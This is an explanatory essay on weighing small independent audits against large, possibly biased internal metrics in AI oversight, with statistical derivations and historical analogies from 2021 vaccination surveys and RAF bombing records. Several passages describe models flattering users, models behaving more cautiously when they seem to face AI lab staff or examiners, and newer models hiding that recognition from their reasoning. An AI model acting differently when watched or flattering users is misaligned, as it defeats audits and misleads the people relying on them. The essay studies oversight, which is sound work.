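# Small Independent Audits and Large Internal Metrics in the Oversight of AI

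## Independent checks, internal metrics and the errors of each

People who oversee AI companies, such as regulators, board members and safety teams, use two kinds of evidence. Most of it is internal metrics, which are figures that the party being overseen produces about itself, usually automatically and in bulk. A much smaller part comes from independent audits, in which people who do not answer to that party choose or collect the evidence. Audits are slow and expensive, so they tend to cover dozens or hundreds of cases, while an internal metric may cover millions. Collecting more data reduces some errors but not others, so the larger sample is not always more reliable.

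In April 2025 OpenAI was deciding whether to release an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The company's evaluations looked good, and so did its A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of users given the old one. But some expert testers had indicated that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, as OpenAI wrote afterwards. The company released the update on 25 April and withdrew it three days later (FXStreet, *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT*, 2025). OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and withdrew it because the model had become noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

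A larger A/B test would not have helped, because people who tried the model liked it, as people often like flattery. OpenAI also had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Still, the episode is weaker evidence for small checks than it looks. The testers were OpenAI's own, so no independent audit took place. To judge their record, we would also need to know how often they felt uneasy about updates that caused no trouble.

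METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, disagreed in part with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

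### What companies count and what outsiders do

Before releasing a model, developers mostly measure it by benchmark scores, the share of a fixed set of tasks it completes. They use the scores to judge whether the model is skilled enough, for example at helping someone make a biological weapon, that the company's own rules require extra safeguards. Once a model is in use, automated monitors read what it does and raise alerts. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI ran such a monitor over tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately provoking bad behaviour as a test, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported through other channels. This is reassuring about failures that employees would notice,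 but it doesn't show whether employees and the monitor both missed others.

Companies also count incidents, but those counts depend on somebody noticing a problem and reporting it. They also survey their staff. Anthropic used a survey of how its employees work with its models as evidence about risk, but METR (2026) judged that the results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes this sort of material in a long chain of numbered claims. It also has a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment. That review may be sharp, but it is not independent, because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

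Outsiders do several different jobs, and the word "audit" covers them loosely. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, separates three functions:

- Confirmation: the assessor examines work that the developer has already done. This can mean re-running key tests with the same prompts and scoring, asking whether a test measures what it claims to measure, or tracing the argument from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe.
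- Robustness: the assessor tests the model afresh with methods of the assessor's own choosing, which may include deliberate attempts to break its safeguards.
- Supplementation: the assessor lends the developer expertise or extra hands for the developer's own testing. This has less to do with judging the developer's claims than with helping to produce the evidence.

Replicating a developer's tests can expose coding mistakes, biased scoring methods, or results that don't hold when a prompt is slightly reworded. But it covers only the questions the developer chose to ask. An outsider who faithfully re-ran OpenAI's evaluations of the GPT-4o update would have confirmed the good scores, because none of those evaluations measured sycophancy. Document review has a further weakness, which the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, in that documents describe the design a company intended, which may differ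 from the system it operates. New tests avoid the developer's assumptions but introduce the assessor's. Assessors' methods also vary in quality, few people have the necessary skills, and the lack of common standards makes results hard to compare.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels for audits, based on how much the auditor has to take on trust. It places the best current practice at the lowest level and describes the top two as not yet feasible. It says that only at the highest level could an auditor rule out materially significant deception by the company. Auditors are nonetheless getting more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models, the raw reasoning those models write before answering, and a wide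 range of non-public information.

### Bias, sampling error and power

Suppose a model fails 10% of the time on some kind of task. An auditor who picks 100 cases at random will usually find between 4 and 16 failures. The difference between the auditor's estimate and the true rate is sampling error, which arises because the auditor looks at only some cases. Halving the typical error takes four times as many cases. With 10,000 cases, the estimate would usually fall between 9.4% and 10.6%.

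Now suppose that the developer scores the same tasks with an automated grader, a program that marks the model's output, and that this grader mistakenly passes half of the failures. The developer's dashboard will show a failure rate of about 5%, whether it covers ten thousand runs or ten million. This kind of error, which collecting more data does not reduce, is called bias. More runs do narrow the reported margin of error, so a biased metric looks more trustworthy as its sample grows without becoming more accurate.

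A very slight bias can make a large dataset much less informative. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky et al., 2026) gives the example of a survey answered by 3 million people in a population of 300 million. If the correlation between responding and giving a particular answer is only 0.005, the survey has an effective sample size of about 400, meaning that its 3 million responses are about as informative as 400 from a simple random sample.

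Small audits have a different weakness, low statistical power, which means they have a low chance of detecting a problem of a given size. If a model fails one time in ten, an auditor who looks at 10 random cases has a 35% chance of seeing no failures. Even an honest and competent auditor may therefore report that all is well.

### How large an audit has to be

Expected squared error is the usual measure for working out how many cases an unbiased audit needs to be more accurate than a huge biased metric. It is the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth, and it equals the square of the bias plus the variance. Variance measures how much the estimate would scatter if someone repeated the whole exercise.

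An unbiased audit has only the variance. If single cases have variance σ², the average of n randomly chosen cases has variance σ²/n. A metric built on millions of cases has almost no variance, so its expected squared error is close to b², where b is its bias. The audit is more accurate when

σ²/n < b², that is, when n > σ²/b².

For pass-or-fail outcomes, σ² equals p(1 − p), where p is the failure rate. At a failure rate of 10%, σ² is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the dashboard is off by 5 percentage points, the break-even is 0.09/0.05², or 36 cases. If it is off by only 1 point, the break-even is 0.09/0.01², or 900 cases. The break-even depends on the size of the dashboard's bias, not on the number of runs behind it. Because the bias is squared, a dashboard five times closer to the truth takes an audit 25 times larger to match.

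Being more accurate on average is a modest achievement, however. At 36 cases the audit's own margin of error is about 10 points either way. Imagine an auditor who wants to show that the dashboard reads too low, and who will say so only when the audit's result would be a less than one-in-twenty fluke if the dashboard were right. With a true rate of 10%, a dashboard at 5% and 36 cases, the auditor needs at least 5 failures to speak up, and will find that many only 29% of the time. Exposing the gap reliably takes several times more cases than matching the dashboard's accuracy does:

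| Dashboard reading when the true rate is 10% | Bias | Cases at which the audit matches the dashboard | Cases for about an 80% chance of exposing the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 points | 36 | 150 |
| 8% | 2 points | 225 | 1,200 |
| 9% | 1 point | 900 | 5,200 |

(The last column uses the standard normal approximation and treats the dashboard's sampling error as zero.) An audit of a few dozen cases can therefore correct a badly wrong metric, but it adds little when the metric is nearly right. An overseer who replaces a dashboard figure that has a 1-point bias with an estimate from 40 cases will usually end up further from the truth.

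### Weighing the two when the bias is unknown

In practice nobody knows b. An overseer who did would subtract it and have no need of the audit. What the overseer has is a rough idea of how far off the metric might be, and the sensible course is to average the two figures, giving more weight to the one with less uncertainty. Let A be the variance of the audit. Let B be the variance of the metric, including uncertainty about its bias. If the errors of the two are independent, and the overseer has already corrected for any bias expected in a known direction, a weight w on the audit gives a combined variance of w²A + (1 − w)²B. That sum is smallest when

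w = B/(A + B).

An audit of 100 cases with a failure rate near 10% has a variance A of 0.09/100, or 0.0009, which is a typical error of 3 percentage points. Suppose the audit finds 12% failures and the dashboard shows 4%. An overseer who trusts the dashboard to within about 1 point has B = 0.0001, gives the audit a weight of 10%, and gets a combined estimate of 4.8%. An overseer who thinks the dashboard could easily be 5 points off has B = 0.0025, gives the audit a weight of 74%, and gets 9.9%. Both calculate correctly, but they differ in how well they think they know the dashboard's bias.

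Doubt about incentives raises B. Sampling error contributes very little to B in a big dataset. With a million runs it adds 0.09/1,000,000, which is less than a thousandth of even the trusting overseer's B. Nearly all of B is uncertainty about bias, which more runs don't reduce. Suppose the trusting overseer comes to think there is a one-in-five chance that people with a stake in the result have made the dashboard's figure 10 percentage points too low. The expected correction is 2 points, which raises the figure from 4% to 6%. The possibility of bias also adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.0016 to the variance, so B rises from 0.0001 to 0.0017. The weight on the same 100-case audit then goes from 10% to 65%, even though the overseer still thinks there is an 80% chance that nobody altered the numbers.

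The size of the disagreement is also evidence. Under the trusting overseer's original assumptions, the two figures should typically differ by about 3 points (the square root of A + B). They differ by 8, two and a half times that, so the overseer should ask whether the dashboard is really accurate to within 1 point, or whether something went wrong in the audit.

### Rare failures

Many of the failures that worry overseers of AI are rare, such as a model sabotaging one task in many thousands. Small random audits are close to useless for detecting them. If failures occur at rate p, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is below 5% when p is above roughly 3/n, so n clean cases let an auditor rule out only those rates with 95% confidence. Thirty clean cases, for example, rule out only failure rates above about 10%. If the true rate were 1 in 100, an auditor would see thirty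 clean cases nearly three times out of four.

Ruling out a problem that occurs in 1 in 100,000 cases requires checking about 300,000 cases and finding no instance of it. At ten minutes a case, that would take one person 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Only automated monitoring operates on that scale. In OpenAI's five months of monitoring, fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs triggered a moderate alert, so an outsider who read 30 runs at random would have had less than a 1 in 300 chance of seeing one that did.

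But the rule for clean results also limits internal metrics, because it counts only cases in which the check would have recognised a failure. Twenty million runs without a top-level alert would rule out rates above about 1 in 7 million if the monitor caught every such failure. If it caught only one in ten, the bound would be ten times weaker, and for misbehaviour it cannot recognise, the runs support no bound at all. Sometimes the check is not running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's screening for dangerous biological content did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people produced some 133 million exchanges there, and the setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging. An absence of alerts from those platforms would have been no evidence that dangerous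 content was absent, however many exchanges there were.

A small team can still find rare failures if it stops sampling at random and searches where failures are most likely, as adversarial testers do. One confirmed case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. But such a search cannot show how often failures occur overall, because the testers chose cases where they expected failures.

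### How incentives get into a metric

Incentive contamination is the distortion of a metric because the people who produce it have a stake in its value. It happens in several ways.

- Choosing what to report: outsiders who see only published results can rarely tell, as Brundage and colleagues point out, whether a company softened or withheld the negative ones.
- Redefining the measure: the August report from Anthropic lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, so "below the threshold" may not mean the same in successive reports.
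- Working to the measure: OpenAI fed users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into the training of GPT-4o, which, The Decoder reported, weakened the main reward signal and undermined earlier safeguards against excessive agreeableness.
- Shading by staff or models: an employee whose bonus depends on a launch may score a borderline failure as a pass, and a model may behave better for an examiner than for a customer.

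Companies can do most of this in good faith. They have to revise thresholds as models change, and a revised threshold can be better than the old one. But to an outside overseer, an honest revision looks the same as a convenient one. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) describes a third-party review which found that the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. A company that loosens a protocol will find it easier to report full compliance, and every figure in its report may be correct.

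Shading by models is the newest and least understood route. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, an independent non-profit lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who the models appeared to be talking to. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that models answered more cautiously, and reasoned longer and more critically, when the other person appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to spot. Outside auditors are not automatically protected, since a model that recognises a company's test may also recognise an auditor's. The dashboard and the audit would then share an error, and the weighting formula, which assumes independent errors, would make the combined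 figure look more certain than it is.

### How audits go wrong

The break-even of 36 cases assumed an unbiased audit. If the audit has a bias, a, its expected squared error is a² + σ²/n, and it is more accurate than the metric only when n > σ²/(b² − a²). If the dashboard is biased by 5 points and the audit by 4, the number of cases needed rises from 36 to 100. If the audit's bias is at least as large as the dashboard's, no number of cases makes the audit more accurate. Independence from the company is valuable because it tends to keep the audit's bias small, but it doesn't guarantee this.

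Limited access can undermine an audit, because the company usually decides what the auditor sees. In November 2026 OpenAI invited Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, to place six evaluators inside the company for four months. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls that a mischaracterisation. If Apollo is right, its findings could be accurate for the part it examined but misleading about everything else. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none. The public may see less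 than the auditor did if the company can redact the report.

The choice of cases can mislead in either direction. An auditor who accepts a list from the company will miss whatever the company left off it. If an auditor instead looks for the most alarming examples, a reader who takes them for a random sample will badly overestimate how common they are. Audits can also go out of date, whereas a dashboard, despite its faults, updates automatically. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes the model or the software around it.

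Auditors also have interests that can bias their findings. Many rely on the companies they examine for fees, access or future invitations, and those who work on site may come to like the people they are supposed to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the plan to embed evaluators inside AI companies was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Auditors can also become too severe when finding more faults improves their reputation or funding. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard terms of engagement to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and a waiting period for people moving between industry and audit jobs. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

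## Vaccination surveys in 2021: a thousand respondents against 250,000

The formulas above require the metric's bias, which an overseer seldom knows. In 2021 statisticians could calculate the bias of several large surveys, because pollsters were asking people whether they had been vaccinated against COVID-19 while governments were counting the vaccinations. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three American surveys with the official count of adults who had received a first dose. The largest survey was the least accurate, and the smallest was the most accurate.

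Neither the respondents nor the organisers stood to gain from a high figure. The case therefore shows how wrong a big dataset can be when nobody has a reason to distort it, but not how much incentives would add to the error.

### How far off the surveys were

The Delphi Group, a research team at Carnegie Mellon University, worked with Facebook to run the largest survey, and Facebook invited a random sample of its users every day. The US Census Bureau ran the Household Pulse survey. The smallest was a poll by the news outlet Axios and the polling company Ipsos. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected the official count from the states.

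| Survey | Responses | Margin of error | Actual error, mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 0.2 points | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 0.8 points | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 3.3 points | 4.2 points |

(The margins are 95% margins, worked out from the sample sizes and the loss of precision that each survey's weighting caused.)

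By mid-May, about 60% of American adults had received a first dose, while the Delphi-Facebook estimate was near 77%. That error of about 17 percentage points was more than 70 times the survey's margin of error. The official figure fell within the Axios-Ipsos margin of error in 10 of 11 waves, and mid-May was presumably the exception.

The official count also had errors. The CDC's first figure for a given day typically rose by 5 or 6% over the following weeks as late reports came in. Bradley and colleagues used the updated counts, then tested how their results would change if these were still wrong by up to 10%. At 60% uptake, a 10% error is 6 percentage points, so Delphi-Facebook's estimate would still be at least 11 points too high. The uncertainty matters more for Axios-Ipsos, because a 5% undercount would explain most of its 4.2-point overestimate.

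### Who answered

Facebook could invite only its own active users, and about 1% of those it invited took part. The Census Bureau could contact only the households for which it had a mobile number or an email address, about 81% of the total, and 6 to 8% of those it contacted responded. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of home addresses, gave tablets to people without internet access, and got answers from about half of the panel members it invited.

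Pollsters try to correct an unbalanced sample by weighting, or counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. Facebook's weights left out education and race. Even after weighting, only 21% of its respondents had no education beyond high school, against 39% of American adults, and less educated people were less likely to have had a dose. But leaving out education and race can't be the whole explanation, because the Census Bureau weighted by both and its estimate was still off by 14 percentage points.

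Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave from March by age and gender alone, much as Facebook did. The estimate rose from 36% to 37%, compared with the official figure of 35% and Delphi-Facebook's 46%. Cruder weighting therefore explained little of the gap, most of which must have come from who was in the sample or how people answered the question. Some relevant traits may also have gone unmeasured. Political allegiance was correlated with both vaccination and willingness to answer surveys, but neither large survey asked about it, and census agencies may not.

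### Meng's identity

In 2018, Xiao-Li Meng, a Harvard statistician and co-author of the paper, published an exact formula for the error of a sample average. It takes only a few lines to derive.

Give every adult in the country two numbers. Y is 1 if the person has had a dose and 0 if not. R is 1 if the survey recorded the person's answer and 0 if not. The average of R over the whole population is f, the fraction sampled. The product RY is 1 only for respondents who have had a dose, so the survey's estimate is the average of RY divided by f. Subtracting the true average of Y gives

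error = [average of RY − f × (average of Y)] / f.

The part in square brackets is the covariance of R and Y. A covariance equals the correlation, ρ, times the standard deviations of the two variables. For R, which is always 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Call the standard deviation of the answers σ. Dividing by f then leaves

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

The correlation ρ measures how strongly responding to the survey is associated with having had a dose. The middle term depends on what fraction of the population the survey reached, and σ measures how much the answers vary.

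For a weighted survey, f is calculated from the sample size after adjusting for the precision lost in weighting. This adjustment reduces Delphi-Facebook's sample from 250,000 to about 169,000. Dividing that by 255 million adults gives an f of 0.00066, so the middle term is about 39. With 60% uptake, σ is √(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.49. An error of 0.17 therefore implies a ρ of 0.17/(39 × 0.49), or about 0.009.

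Delphi-Facebook's correlation of 0.009 was some 140 times larger than a simple random sample of the same population would typically produce, though it would count as negligible in most research. In a simple random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance, typically by 1/√N for a population of size N, which is about 0.00006 for 255 million people. The same small correlation therefore causes more error in a larger population, relative to the error that chance alone would cause.

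### Effective sample size

To find the size m of the simple random sample that would be as accurate as the survey, set its expected squared error, σ²/m, equal to the square of the survey's error:

σ²/m = ρ² × ((1 − f)/f) × σ².

The σ² cancels, and the solution for m is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (f/(1 − f)) × (1/ρ²).

With f at 0.00066 and ρ at 0.009, the effective sample size is about 8, meaning that the 250,000 responses were about as informative about national uptake as responses from eight people picked at random. The break-even formula, σ²/b², gives the same result with the observed error in place of b. This method gives about 12 for the Household Pulse and about 140 for Axios-Ipsos, but the Axios-Ipsos figure is uncertain because chance alone can shift the error of a 1,000-person poll by a percentage point or two.

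Twice as many responses would double the effective size only if ρ stayed the same, and it usually wouldn't. If Facebook had sent twice as many invitations and the same sorts of people had answered, the error would still have been 17 points. The fraction f would have doubled, ρ would have risen by a factor of √2, and the effective size would still have been 8.

A later election poll shows the same pattern across American states. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, examined a 60,000-person survey from the 2024 presidential election, whose organisers had picked respondents to resemble the adult population. The survey underestimated Donald Trump's vote in every state. The effective sample size was 13 for California's 4,035 respondents, 17 for Wyoming's 88, and between 12 and 22 for nearly all the other states. Chooi used unweighted answers from all respondents,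 including people who were undecided or didn't plan to vote, which lowers any candidate's share. But the typical state error for Trump was still 11 points among likely voters, compared with 13 among all respondents.

### Smaller surveys that also failed

*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison in India, where the Facebook survey also ran. It compared the Facebook survey with a telephone survey by CVoter, a polling organisation that drew its respondents at random, and checked both against the government's vaccination records from May to September 2021. The median weekly samples were 25,000 for Facebook and 2,700 for CVoter. Facebook's estimates were too high by 37 points on average and CVoter's by 14, and the median effective sample sizes were 2 and 9. CVoter's survey was more accurate but still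 too inaccurate to rely on, since a random sample of 2,700 would have had a margin of error of about 2 points.

The Facebook sample went wrong by including too many college-educated people. After weighting, 74% of its respondents had been to college, compared with 13% of Indian adults. CVoter's weighted sample matched the census almost perfectly on gender, age, education and urban-rural split, but its estimate was still off by 14 points. Matching the population on every recorded trait therefore doesn't ensure that a sample matches it on the trait being surveyed.

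Bradley and colleagues checked three other American online polls, and two of them also missed the official figure. Data for Progress, with about 1,000 respondents, did roughly as well as Axios-Ipsos. The estimates from the Harris Poll, with about 2,000, and Morning Consult, with about 30,000 a week, were too low. Harris had asked people to describe their "mindset" about getting the vaccine when it became available, and offered "I have already received a COVID-19 vaccine" as the last of five answers. Another pollster, YouGov, tried two wordings in the same poll and got results about 14 points apart. That gap is as large as the Household Pulse's entire error, and it was not caused by differences in who responded.

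### The designers' reply

Reinhart and Tibshirani, who helped run the Facebook survey, answered an earlier version of the criticism in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They accepted that their survey overestimated vaccination and that a large sample does not guarantee accuracy, but they objected to judging the survey by national uptake alone.

The Delphi Group had designed the survey in the spring of 2020 to spot local outbreaks within days. A poll of 1,000 people could not have tracked individual cities and counties, which required tens of thousands of responses a day. For much of the pandemic, the share of respondents who knew somebody ill nearby rose and fell with officially reported cases.

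Reinhart and Tibshirani also tested how well the survey ranked the states by vaccination rate, which an official would need to know when deciding where to send help. In late March the survey's ranking agreed only weakly with the CDC's, but most states then had similar rates, so any survey would have struggled. In a simulation, a random sample needed nearly 4,000 people to do as well as the survey did that week, and more than 15,000 for some other weeks. An effective size of 8 or 20 is therefore right for the national average but far too low for ranking states. The October version of the critics' own paper supports this, reporting that the rank correlation rose from 0.31 in March to 0.78 in May, where 1 would be a perfect match. The survey's figures for individual states were still at least 16 points too high on average, so an official could have used it by then to see which states were behind,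 but not how many of their people had had a dose.

Reinhart and Tibshirani's last objection is that ρ, as Bradley and colleagues calculated it, mixes errors in people's answers with bias in who responds. Meng's identity assumes that the recorded answers are true, but Bradley and colleagues calculated ρ from the total error, which includes the effects of lies, misunderstandings and poor wording. Reinhart and Tibshirani imagine a perfectly random sample whose interviewer is so intimidating that everybody claims to be vaccinated. The calculated ρ would be large even though the respondents were chosen properly. They also imagine a survey that only vaccinated people answer, with a question so confusing that half of them get it backwards. If half the population is vaccinated, the estimate is exactly right and ρ is zero, despite the bad sample and the bad question.

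Wording may also have mattered in the real surveys. Axios-Ipsos asked "Do you personally know anyone who has already received the COVID-19 vaccine?" and let people answer that they had received it themselves, that a relative had, or that somebody else had. Reinhart and Tibshirani suggest, as one possibility, that unvaccinated people found this easier to answer honestly than a plain yes-or-no question.

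This objection leaves open how much of the 17-point error came from who responded and how much from what they said. It does not change the size of the error or the effective sample size, which depends only on the total error. The confusing-question example is more worrying for an overseer, because a metric that agrees with an audit once may do so only because two errors happen to cancel.

### When bias stays constant

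Both large vaccination surveys exaggerated the rise in uptake because their bias grew, from a few points in January to 17 and 14 points in May. Biased data can still show a trend accurately if the bias is constant, since it cancels out when one week's figure is subtracted from the next.

Reinhart and Tibshirani show that a survey's bias can grow as uptake rises, even if nobody's willingness to respond changes. Suppose that half the population is twice as likely as the other half to have had a dose, and four times as likely to answer the survey. That half then makes up 80% of respondents. When true uptake is 15%, the rates in the two halves are 20% and 10%, and the survey shows 18%. When true uptake is 60%, the rates are 80% and 40%, and the survey shows 72%. The bias grows from 3 points to 12, although the same kinds of people are answering, because the survey overstates uptake by a fifth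 at every level.

In this example the survey also exaggerates every change by a fifth. That hardly matters over a week, because uptake moves only a few points. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the Indian study, reports effective sample sizes from real data. The Facebook survey's median effective sample size was about 15 for the level of American uptake and 10,113 for the change from one week to the next. The Indian figures were 2 and 1,922.

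The median error in the weekly change in the United States was 0.7 points, while uptake was rising by about 3 points a week. With fresh random samples, the error in the change over 14 weeks would be no larger than over one. But errors that are mostly in the same direction add up, and 0.7 points a week for 14 weeks comes to about 10 points. The survey was still good at showing when the pace of vaccination changed. Yang and colleagues looked for turning points in that pace during 2021 and found four periods in which the survey and the CDC data overlapped.

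A dashboard with a steady flaw would behave similarly. With the grader that passes half of a model's failures, a fall in the true failure rate from 10% to 4% would appear as a fall from 5% to 2%, with the right direction and timing but half the size. But if the developer replaces the grader halfway through, the trend may be meaningless. The Census Bureau caused a similar break in its data when it added "unsure" to its question about willingness to be vaccinated. About 6.6% of respondents chose the new answer, and the bureau counted them as hesitant.

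Bias can even change direction. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (von Glasenapp, 2025) compared German surveys with official vaccination records. Among people aged 18 to 59, seven of the eight surveys that began before July 2021 underestimated the vaccination rate, and 23 of the 26 later ones overestimated it. The earlier and later surveys were mostly different ones with different methods, so the results don't show that any single survey's bias changed. But they do show that it is risky to combine several surveys into one trend or apply one survey's correction to another.

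Sometimes an old correction still works. Chooi adjusted the 2024 election survey results using the average ρ for Trump voters from the 2016 edition, without using any 2024 votes. The typical state error fell from 13 points to 5. The correction worked because the bias was similar in both years, with the same candidate standing, but Chooi warns that the bias might be different next time.

### Combining the two for small areas

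A poll of 1,000 people has about 20 respondents per American state, too few to say much about any of them. Kawano and colleagues tested whether a large biased sample can fill such gaps. They treated census records of about 1.5 million Californians as a complete population and tried to estimate the share with means-tested public health cover in each of 281 areas. They had a random sample of about 7,300 people and a biased one of about 74,000, and they varied the bias. The typical errors per area for three of their methods were:

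| Data used | Large sample off by 3 points | Off by 6 points | Off by 19 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample only | 5.7 points | 5.7 points | 5.7 points |
| Both samples, correcting for age, race and sex | 3.3 points | 5.4 points | 16.8 points |
| Both samples, correcting for health cover as well | 2.2 points | 2.4 points | 4.0 points |

Adding the large sample helped a good deal when its bias was mild, but with a severe bias, adding it and correcting only for age, race and sex made the estimates about three times worse than leaving it out. The most accurate method used both samples' records of who had health insurance to estimate how much being insured affected a person's chance of being in the large sample. Even this method's 95% uncertainty ranges contained the true figure only 77% of the time when the bias was most severe.

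## Wartime reporting: bombing accuracy in 1941 and enemy strength in Vietnam

The vaccination surveys were wrong even though nobody running them wanted a high figure. In wartime, the people who supply the figures often have a stake in them. British bomber crews in 1941 reported how well their own attacks had gone, and American commanders in Vietnam reported on a war they had said they were winning. In each case a civilian with a little evidence of a different kind concluded that the official figures were badly wrong. The British accepted the main finding within weeks, but historians still argue about the Vietnam figures.

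### What the bomber crews reported

RAF Bomber Command had mostly stopped attacking Germany by day because it had lost half the aircraft involved in two daylight operations in December 1939. At night, crews worked out their position largely from their speed, course and the forecast wind, then looked for the target by the light of the moon or flares. Intelligence officers questioned the crews after they landed. If a crew believed it had bombed the target, its aircraft was recorded as having attacked it.

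Many of the false reports were honest. Air Vice-Marshal Coningham, who commanded one of the bomber groups, collected cases from 1940 in which crews had strayed by up to a hundred miles, bombed through a gap in the clouds and come home convinced they had hit the right place. Even crews who could not find their own airfields afterwards were "nearly always" just as sure. Crews admitted failure when they knew of it. On one night in February 1941, the crews of only seven of the 44 Wellington bombers sent to Gelsenkirchen claimed to have carried out the attack.

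There were also signs of exaggeration. A civilian adviser called Dewdney toured the bomber stations in January 1941, and at every one people hinted that other squadrons' claims were inaccurate. He thought the claims depended a good deal on the intelligence officers who questioned the crews. The more experienced crews seemed to him less optimistic.

Photographs had already contradicted the crews several times. In March 1940, 41 crews claimed to have bombed a seaplane base on the island of Sylt, but photographs showed no apparent damage. By December 1940, 196 aircraft had reported dropping 260 tons of bombs on two oil plants at Gelsenkirchen. Daylight photographs later taken by Spitfires showed no major damage to the plants and few craters nearby.

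Headquarters doubted some claims. Sir Richard Peirse, the head of Bomber Command, estimated in October 1940 that only one in three of the aircraft he sent on shorter flights attacked the main target, and one in five on longer ones. But the photographs had little lasting effect on his commanders. In December 1940, after seeing pictures of a raid on Mannheim, Coningham concluded that his crews' navigation methods were inadequate. A month later he told Peirse that all his pilots could attack oil plants on moonless nights if the weather was good.

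### The Butt Report

Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, assigned a wider check to David Bensusan-Butt, an economist in the War Cabinet's secretariat who did not answer to Bomber Command. Butt examined 633 photographs that night bombers had taken in June and July 1941, and compared the place each one showed with where the crew said it had been. He also reviewed operational summaries and other records, and reported on 18 August.

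| Aircraft recorded as having attacked their target | Share that came within five miles of it |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany as a whole | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region | 1 in 10 |
| Any target, full moon | 2 in 5 |
| Any target, no moon | 1 in 15 |

Five miles was a generous standard. A circle of that radius covers more than 75 square miles, so many of the aircraft Butt counted as successes would have dropped their bombs in open country. He also left out aircraft whose crews had not claimed to attack. Including them lowers the share that came within five miles by a third, to about 22% of the aircraft sent.

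The number of photographs was not the main weakness, since a random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of about 4 percentage points on the overall figure. The records implied that every aircraft in this group had reached its target, when only a third had, a bias of 67 points. With a bias that large, the break-even formula gives a sample size of less than one, which means that a single photograph chosen at random would have been a better guide, on average, than the records. The figures for particular regions and phases of the moon rest on fewer photographs and are less certain.

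### Which crews carried cameras

But the photographs were not a random sample. According to the RAF Museum, Bomber Command had 13 suitable cameras in December 1940 and 75 by March 1941, and Butt's investigation covered only about 10% of sorties. Anxious crews who were still learning the procedure had to release the flash and work the shutter by hand during the most dangerous part of the flight. Nearly half the photographs were taken at a moment other than the bombing. Butt used them anyway, because he could compare the place in the picture with the position the navigator had calculated.

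Squadron commanders decided which crews carried the cameras. Air Vice-Marshal Saundby, a senior officer at Bomber Command, suggested that commanders tended to choose the crews they trusted least, which would have made the force look less accurate than it was. Sir Arthur Harris, who took over Bomber Command in 1942, later said that the cameras went to the best crews. If he was right, the bombing was even less accurate than Butt reported. Neither man seems to have offered figures.

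Even a strong bias of the kind Saundby suspected would not have made the official records accurate. If crews without cameras had been twice as accurate as those with them, with two-thirds coming within five miles of the target, about 37% of all recorded attacks would still have missed by more than five miles. The daylight pictures of Gelsenkirchen also suggested that the records were inaccurate, and they did not depend on which bombers carried cameras. According to a post-war estimate, 49% of the bombs that Bomber Command dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 fell in open country.

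### The air staff's objections and the change of policy

Peirse wrote on the report that such poor accuracy could not have produced "the damage which is known to have been achieved". Another commander, Air Vice-Marshal Carr, argued that a crew might have attacked the right target even if its photograph did not show it. Saundby said that the weather in June and July had been unusually bad, and that a tenth of sorties could not represent the whole force.

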